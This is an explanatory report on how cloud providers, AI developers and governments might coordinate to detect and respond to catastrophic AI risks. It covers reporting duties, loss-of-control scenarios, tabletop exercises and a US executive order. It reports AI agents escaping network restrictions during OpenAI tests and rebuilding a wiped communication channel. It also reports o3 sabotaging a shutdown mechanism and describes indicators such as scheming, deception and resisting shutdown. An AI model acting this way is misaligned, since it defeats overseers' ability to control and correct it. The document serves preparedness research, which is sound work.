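# Coordination among cloud providers, AI developers and governments to prevent catastrophic AI risk

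## What cloud providers, AI developers and governments each control

Coordination to prevent catastrophic AI risk means that cloud providers, AI developers and governments warn one another about dangerous AI systems and act on the warnings. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. Cloud providers rent out the computing power that those models need, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest. Governments hold intelligence about hostile states and criminals, and can compel people by law. Most arrangements for coordination are recent, and many are only proposals.

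Developers and cloud providers already depend on each other commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from other companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, whose count misses some chips.

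### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), following the British government, defines a frontier model roughly as one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to write into a statute. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better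 known as Executive Order 14409, defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability in cyber operations, with a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets through classified tests. The choice of definition determines who can tell whether a model counts. A cloud provider can estimate the number of operations from its own billing records, but measuring hacking skill requires access to the model.

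Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot monitor how people use them or recall the copies. "Open-weight" is a broader term than "open source", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves for models whose other essential parts, such as code and training data, are also public.

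Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

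That list mixes two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm by people who use a model as a tool. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is an easier condition to meet.

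*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI, drawing on a brief by a United Nations scientific panel. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using to communicate, but they built another within days once testing restarted. People eventually stopped the agents, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition, though it arguably meets the European one.

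### Who sees what, and who can act

| Party | What it sees | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Who rents which chips, for how long, and how hard the chips work | Cut off a customer | Any view of what a model can do |
| Developer | Test results, safety problems, users' conversations | Change, restrict or withdraw the models it hosts | State intelligence; any hold over rivals' models or published weights |
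| Government | Classified intelligence, threats across many sectors | Investigate, prosecute, legislate | Its own window into the models |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Attacks and faults in its own systems | Patch, disconnect, restore | Early word of what new models can attack |

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six providers. Providers hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, and they record which chips a customer requested, for how many hours, how much power the machines used and the traffic between them. By design, they don't see customers' code or data. A provider can probably still work out whether a customer is training a large model or serving one to users, and roughly how much computation the job took. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs of ten different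 designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubt that figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers behind the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Data on power use and network traffic also can't show whether a model is able to write malware.

Misuse is even harder for cloud providers to spot. A criminal who uses a developer's chatbot is the developer's customer, so the cloud provider's records show only the developer. A burst of computation might reveal someone who rents chips directly to hunt for software flaws. But according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), it is uncertain whether such use is unusual enough to stand out, and questionable whether closer monitoring at that scale would be legal or commercially viable.

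A cloud provider can close a customer's account, and providers routinely do. But when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, a provider could not single out one dangerous model among a customer's jobs without looking at the customer's code or data. If the customer is a large developer, closing the account would shut down everything else the developer runs on that provider's cloud.

Developers have information that the cloud provider cannot see, including what went into training, what safety problems arose and how the model scored on internal tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than any released to the public. Developers screen some users and often close accounts that they find engaged in crime. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model reaches a given level of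 dangerous capability.

Even so, developers can misread their own systems. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the developer knows the model best but doesn't know the full circumstances of each use. A request to probe a water company's network, for example, looks much the same whether it comes from the company's security staff or from an intruder. Developers also control only their own models, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no company can slow the others' work.

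Governments can supply some of the missing context. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the US government has intelligence on foreign threats and long experience of running secure facilities. Some of that intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would expose sources or methods, but the government can still use it. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models by agreement with developers, works with national laboratories on tests that draw on classified data about chemical and biological weapons. Companies also give governments information, since they gather threat intelligence of their own. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, monitor attacks together.

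The government's weakness is its limited access to frontier AI. The US state helped to fund and build many earlier technologies, but frontier AI developed inside private companies, and CSET describes the critical information about its capabilities as siloed there. Executive Order 14409 seeks access through a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Its only use of legal force is an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which usually takes effect after the crime and does not restrict the model itself. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to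 the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, state and national laws bind only those within their jurisdiction.

The damage may fall on a fourth party, the operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water, banking and hospitals, who have to do the repairs whoever was at fault. Many of them are small, and the White House order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, a central body that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms reported flaws and helps to get patches out in order of urgency. Operators cannot patch a flaw they have not heard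 of, and at present the first to know of it may well be the developer whose model found it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders' knowledge should not depend on one firm's voluntary disclosure, and so calls for reporting regimes and secure channels. Attacks can also spread from one sector to another, so CSET wants the Department of Homeland Security, which already works with the agencies responsible for each sector, to lead the preparations.

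### Why parties that would all gain may still not cooperate

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that no single party has authority across all of this, and a good response needs several of them at once. They may still fail to pool what they know, even though doing so appears to benefit them all, because of what economists call a collective action problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the textbook version, from the economist Mancur Olson, in which each contributor gives something up but changes the total only a little, and so does better by holding back and enjoying what the others provide.

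Suppose three firms have each discovered a different danger. A firm that reports its danger loses 3, in lawyers' time, embarrassment and secrets given away. Each report is worth 2 to each of the three firms, including the reporter, because all of them can then take precautions. A report is therefore worth 6 in total, but the reporter gains only 2 and loses 3, so it keeps quiet. The other two reason the same way, and every firm ends with 0. If all three reported, each would gain 6 and lose 3, ending with 3. But even a firm that trusts the other two to report does better by staying silent, because it then ends with 4 instead of 3. Now suppose that legal protection for firms that report reduces the reporter's loss to 1. Each firm then gains 1 overall from its own report, whatever the others do, so all three report.

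Rival AI companies plausibly benefit from each other's warnings, since a disaster at one would hurt the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares such a disaster to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in its likely effect on public trust. Mengesha finds that the benefits of preparing for AI emergencies spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby.

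But lowering the cost of reporting may not be enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* raises the possibility that AI governance is an assurance problem, in which each party would cooperate if it could count on the others to do so. In a modified version of the invented example, the reports are worth 6 to each firm if all three firms report, and nothing otherwise. If reporting costs 3, a firm that reports gains 3 when both others report and loses 3 when either doesn't. Universal reporting and universal silence are therefore both stable, because no firm benefits from switching alone. Cutting the cost to 1 reduces the possible loss to 1, but three wary firms could still stay silent. Mengesha reports that in experiments modelled on climate policy, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate. As a remedy, he favours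 a form of precommitment in which each party discloses in advance what it would do in a given emergency.

Neither remedy helps when a developer sees nothing to report, so someone else has to notice the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a hypothetical founder who sincerely believes that the safety problem is solved, dismisses the few outsiders able to examine the system, and releases it.

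Proposals for coordination differ on who should have the central role. Executive Order 14409 gives it to government, with the Treasury leading the creation of the clearinghouse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a dedicated professional body, such as an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange warnings, but does not specify who would belong or who would make decisions. *AI Integrity* (2026) would put five developers, four data centre operators and the national security agencies in a single ISAC. Heim and colleagues place cloud providers between developers and the regulator.

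The other choice is whether to make participation compulsory. In the first version of the invented example, a firm loses 1 by reporting, so a fine of more than 1 for not reporting would be enough to make it report if the authorities always found out. If they discovered one in ten failures to report, the fine would have to exceed 10. A duty to report therefore works best where someone other than the reporting firm can see the danger.

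## The disasters that planners prepare for

Who sees a danger first depends on the kind of disaster. Planners mostly prepare for four kinds: AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, AI help with biological weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the last three at an early stage, from the US government's standpoint.

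For each danger, Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible scenario and asked whether officials would hear of it (detection), whether the news would reach someone senior enough to act (escalation), and whether that person could do anything useful in time (response). The scenarios rest on disputed assumptions, including that AI progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do AI research, and that developers may be unable to control the goals of the systems they build. Wasil and colleagues argue that these assumptions are plausible but don't estimate how likely they are.

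### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out something like banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Axios.

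The first sign of an attack might come from a developer that finds a group of users employing its model to look for weaknesses in, say, hospital software. That would give some warning before the attack. If the developer misses them, the first sign is the failure of the targeted systems, and their operator probably can't tell whether AI was involved. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says every group has a fragmented view of such an attack. It thinks policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI. But they lack evidence of how much AI adds to an attack and with what effects, because most work over the past three years has gone into testing what models can do.

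An attack of this kind could reach many victims within hours, since software can work on many targets at once and small operators often buy the same products. The developer would have to close the attackers' accounts and warn its rivals, because the attackers could switch to another company. The cloud provider would have to suspend any servers the attackers had rented. Operators would disconnect and restore their systems. The government would match reports from all three groups and warn operators that the attackers had not yet reached.

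### Help with biological weapons

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company tests a new model and finds that it has dangerous capabilities. Engineers add safeguards meant to stop it from answering questions about biological weapons. Some of the company's scientists warn that they can't rule out ways to bypass these safeguards, but the managers think the dangers are overblown and publish the model's weights. Within a few months, somebody discovers a cheap way to bypass the safeguards.

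The first warning sign, then, is an argument inside the company before release, which only employees know about. Wasil and colleagues therefore want officials to interview developers' staff regularly, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise reports of such warnings. After release, nobody is well placed to spot a problem. The developer can no longer track the model, and a cloud provider might host copies without knowing. The next sign could be patients in hospitals, and a disease with a long incubation period would spread before doctors recognised an outbreak.

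Nearly every useful measure therefore has to come before release. The developer would have to withhold the weights, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could forbid publication of the few most dangerous models or demand evidence of safety first. After release, the work would fall mainly on health authorities and on the firms that screen purchases of biological materials.

Ordinary cyber emergency plans are poorly suited to this disaster, as The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) explains. Australia's plan covers events that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that teaches someone to make a weapon does none of that, because nobody has broken into anything. Officials who used the cyber plan would be unsure who was in charge and would call the wrong people.

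### Theft of model weights

Intelligence agencies may be the only ones with advance warning of this disaster. In this scenario, a US developer has a very powerful model and intends to pause work on it until better safeguards exist. The agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may try to steal it. One of those states succeeds, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones.

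Here the government has to warn the company, but the intelligence behind the warning may be too sensitive to share. Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can recall the weights once a thief has a copy. The government could require a security lockdown of the data centre that holds the weights, or disrupt the attacker's operations. The developer would have to reduce the number of staff with access. If the weights are in a cloud provider's building, the provider would have to carry out much of the lockdown. That may be an advantage, since in the scenario large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft have better security than OpenAI or Anthropic.

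### Loss of control

The remaining story begins with a developer that uses its own model to speed up its research. The previous model made research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests show that the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety team asks the company to slow down, but managers refuse because they fear a less careful rival will build more capable AI first. Within days or months, the system is far more capable than its overseers, who by then rely on security measures that earlier versions of it designed.

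As with biological weapons, employees see the first signs, but there may be much less time to act. Wasil and colleagues want the government, within 48 hours, to halt work on the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. They expect larger steps to follow, probably including nationalising AI development and seeking an agreement with China. The developer would have to stop the project while it thinks it is ahead of its competitors, and the cloud provider would have to look for copies of the system running elsewhere in its data centres.

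They regard escalation as one of the gaps. A junior official who hears that a model has become very good at AI research may not know whom to call, and a senior official may not see why that is an emergency.

A year later the research institute RAND published a fuller study of this danger alone. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found problems at every stage:

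- Detection: experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and models may behave differently in a test than in use.
- Escalation: companies' safety frameworks take inconsistent approaches, and no clear threshold marks when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
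- Containment: firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast-acting containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and improve the flow of information, including by tracking computing resources. Cloud providers would contribute mostly to this flow of information, since they hold the records a government would need.

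In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, try to supply the missing threshold. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies, in which analysts first list indicators, the behaviours that would in theory signal trouble, and then collect indications, the documented cases of those behaviours. They drew their list of indicators from interviews, two crisis exercises and four closed meetings held between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts.

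It has seven indicators. Four are deception, manipulation of vulnerable people, resistance to shutdown or correction, and acquiring resources without permission. The other three are scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate), goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an objective that looked right in training but is wrong in other settings) and drift (a gradual loss of good behaviour over successive deployments).

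The warning levels run from 0 to 5:

| Level | What analysts would have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in systems in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread cases, measurable harm, signs of strategic concealment |
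| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found evidence of all seven indicators. In one set of experiments, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it in some models. Tkeshelashvili's team decline to say what level the world has reached, but they write that the indicators have appeared in real use as well as in laboratories, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by their own definitions.

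They acknowledge that a future system might fail in a way that no indicator covers, that such systems may already be in use on a large scale by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain a problem after noticing it. A weakness that matters more for coordination is that the level goes up only when someone learns of incidents in real use. Developers hold most of that information, so a developer can keep the level low by not disclosing incidents. The scheme also separates research from real use, and the OpenAI agents that got from internal tests into another company's systems in 2026 don't fit clearly into either category.

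Other work on thresholds focuses on when to involve other governments. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, and stresses that escalation must happen while cross-border containment is still possible. China has gone furthest with a national plan. The Strategist reports that China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee's safety framework recognises both AI-enabled weapons and loss of control.

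### An invented emergency, hour by hour

The United States has no equivalent. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit, notes that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The following emergency is hypothetical. It assumes that the only reporting duty is the one California's SB 53 places on developers, and that no contract requires the parties to warn one another. It leaves out any duties that real hospitals may have under health or cybersecurity rules. The right-hand column marks each point where the response depends on a message that nobody is required to send.

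| Hour | What happens | Message nobody has to send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cloud provider notices that a dozen new accounts with shared payment details are exchanging heavy traffic, day and night, with one developer's model. It can't see the content. | 1. Cloud provider to developer: these accounts look odd. |
| 10 | The developer matches the traffic to its own users and reads their conversations. They have been using its model to prepare an attack on software that many hospitals run. It closes their accounts. | 2. Developer to CISA: this is what we found, and this is the target. |
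| 14 | The group opens accounts with a second developer and a second cloud provider. | 3. First developer to its rivals and to other cloud providers: look out for these users. |
| 30 | A hospital group's network fails. Staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. Managers take it for an ordinary criminal attack. | 4. Hospital group to CISA: we are down, and this software failed first. |
| 40 | A CISA analyst notices that the developer and the hospital group have named the same software. | 5. CISA to first developer: the attack has happened, and patients are at risk. |
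| 48 | CISA has to decide whom else to tell. The software's maker has no fix yet. | 6. CISA to the maker and to other hospitals: disconnect this product. |
| 60 | The second developer finds the group among its users and closes the accounts. | 7. Second developer to CISA: they were here too, and these were their next targets. |
| 72 | The maker issues a temporary fix. Most large hospitals have disconnected the product in time. Two small ones never got the warning, and their networks fail. | |

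If each of the seven messages independently had a 90% chance of going out in time, all seven would do so about 48% of the time (0.9^7). The real odds could be better, because one warning makes the next more likely and the response doesn't need every message. CISA could warn other hospitals based on message 4 alone, but it would know nothing about the AI model, and the group would keep using the model.

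SB 53 helps less than it seems to. At hour 10 nobody has been hurt, so even if the developer's discovery counts as a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days to report it. By hour 30 patients may well be in enough danger for the 24-hour deadline to apply, but the developer doesn't yet know that its former users are responsible. It learns this from message 5, which is voluntary, so meeting the 24-hour deadline depends on someone choosing to send that message.

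At hour 48 CISA must choose between a public alert and a private warning. A public alert would reach the small hospitals, but it would also tell other criminals where to look before a fix exists. A private warning would avoid that, but CISA would need to know which hospitals run the software. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France discussed a similar choice. The officials thought specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations would be more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of who was exposed.

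### What tabletop exercises have found

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to CISA, which ran the event. They worked through how they would share information after a security incident in a system that uses AI. CyberScoop (2024) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies, and the FBI and the NSA among the agencies. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed. CISA didn't disclose the scenario, which is standard practice, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how severe the test was.

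Cloud providers and developers met officials again in April 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that 14 executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), they discussed a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific, and the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences. The exercise did not test whether the companies would warn one another.

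RAND's exercises have produced much fuller accounts of what goes wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour scenario that was run four times in 2025, with participants playing the US president's most senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

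The participants couldn't settle on a response without knowing the attacker, because the options were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They did identify steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

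Participants also found that they lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. In all four runs they tried to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed help from the companies that build and run the systems, and some looked to a partnership with AI developers to analyse the AI itself. In one run participants realised that the attacker might have compromised the telephone and internet links they planned to use to organise the response.

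In European exercises run by Shamir and colleagues, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Because no one had agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so any leverage the government had over the first developer no longer helped.

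Both groups of participants wanted plans made in advance, the ability to analyse AI systems independently, and better links with companies. But both groups played government roles, so neither set of results shows how a developer or cloud provider would respond to a request for help. Smith and colleagues' participants were all officials or analysts. Of the 50 across the four runs, 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in a single run. In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech that included a possible biological attack, faculty members played OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as governments. This shows only how professors think those companies would act, though they may be right.

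Other exercises have aimed mainly to inform the people taking part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation on AI and national security held in Washington in April 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later concluded from that kind of exercise that policymakers had little idea what loss of control could involve. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. AI companies have also been planning for threats to themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) broke the story of their executives' preparations. According to Raw Story, these concern how the public and Washington might turn on them. Even thorough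 preparation for such a backlash may not include a plan for telling a hospital what the company knows.

Exercises like these are good at exposing questions nobody has thought about, and Smith and colleagues use them because a game can help map a problem whose important factors are still unknown. The exercises can't show how likely a disaster is, and their designers determine much of the outcome. FlowGPT's open-weight rival, for example, appeared because the designers wrote it into the scenario. Repeating a scenario with one thing changed would reveal more, and Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants can quickly identify the attacker. If participants still couldn't agree on what to do, that would show that attribution was not the main obstacle.

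A discussion also can't show whether people would do what they say. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills, which would test the procedures themselves. In *Train as you fight* (2026), West and Gologorsky similarly argue that in government cybersecurity, only realistic exercises expose the blind spots that plans and checklists leave. In a drill of the hospital emergency, the cloud provider's night shift would have to find the right phone number at the developer, and someone there would have to answer. But a practice warning carries no risk of liability or reputational damage for the sender, so a successful drill is only weak evidence that a company would send a real warning.

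## The case for voluntary partnership led by government

The current US administration expects AI companies to send such warnings voluntarily, and the government can compare them with its own intelligence. Suppose a developer learns that its model can break into a common water-pump controller, and an intelligence agency learns that a foreign military has bought several of the same controllers to study. Either discovery might not get attention for a month on its own, but the two together are urgent. Only the government is likely to know both, because companies can share their secrets with it, but it often can't share its own with them.

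The administration also argues that compulsion would slow the industry. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump attributes the country's lead in AI partly to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, calls AI systems "the most powerful tools we have ever had to harden our cyber infrastructure" (SOFX, *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*). If he is right, a rule that slows American AI would also delay security repairs at American hospitals and banks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that "the risk of not being first is high". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that he also rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown to allow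 more time for evaluation.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order created, allows government and industry to coordinate patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. A company that expects a subpoena will probably talk to its lawyers before it talks to the government, which could use up the hours needed for a fast response.

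Government can also offer companies something that their rivals can't. In the earlier example with three firms, a firm that reported a danger lost 3 and gained 2, so it kept quiet. Suppose the government gives a classified briefing, worth 2 to each firm, to those that report. A firm that reports then gains 4 and loses 3, whatever the others do, so it has a reason to report even without a law. This works only if the briefing goes solely to firms that report. If the government would warn the silent firms anyway, as it surely would when lives were at stake, they would get the 2 without reporting and the incentive would disappear.

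### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In late May, the White House postponed a draft nearly identical to the AI executive order Trump later signed. It had already invited AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The section on frontier models gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a framework for access.

A classified cyber benchmark defines which models count as covered frontier models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

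Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objects that the labelling is not voluntary. The NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). But a developer that could see the test might train its model to score just below the threshold, and a published ranking would show thieves which model to steal. A developer that does not take part may still avoid the label until release, because it is unclear how the NSA would test an unreleased model without the developer's help. After release, the NSA could presumably use the model as any customer would.

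If a developer does take part, the government's window of up to 30 days ends when trusted partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September. Some press accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count the 30 days back from the public release instead, which in this example would start officials' access about a month later. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered only three days would still be taking part. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming.

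The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access lets those partners use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers can use it to do the same. In the hospital emergency described earlier, a hospital group or the maker of its software might have found the flaw weeks before the criminals did. But a small utility that isn't chosen as a partner doesn't get this extra time.

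| Step | Who decides | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Label a model as "covered" | Director of the NSA | No |
| Give the government early access | Developer | Yes |
| Choose trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes |
| Release the model | Developer | The section authorises no licence or preclearance |

The order's refusal of licensing applies only to that section, and agencies keep their existing legal powers. The government also had other means, and in the same month it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

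### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor, for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, that those companies had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. The two accounts could both be true if officials changed the draft after the companies commented.

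Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the 4 August briefing, along with smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement, so these lists are the best available evidence of who joined. Neither reporter names Amazon, whose cloud runs much of Anthropic's work, though it may have attended. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

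Nolan pieced together some of the contents from people familiar with the process and from other press reports:

- A covered model is closed (its developer keeps the weights), state of the art and a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials from across the administration will review them.
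- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

The limit on employees' use could matter for loss of control, because that danger may begin while a company is using a new model internally. But a review that starts when the model is nearly ready for launch comes after most of that use.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the models that most worry US officials, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary US framework was never likely to cover them. The omission matters more for American developers that publish their weights, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Some of these developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

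The secrecy has annoyed people who otherwise disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight in a civilian agency, objected to burying it inside the national security establishment. On the day of the briefing, Senate Democrats complained of a lack of clarity, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

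The White House official told Axios that unclassified material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone. That explains why officials are allowed to keep the framework private, but it doesn't give a reason to do so. Confidentiality makes sense for the benchmark and for companies' trade secrets, but less sense for the definition of a covered model, which a company that missed the briefing needs in order to decide whether to take part.

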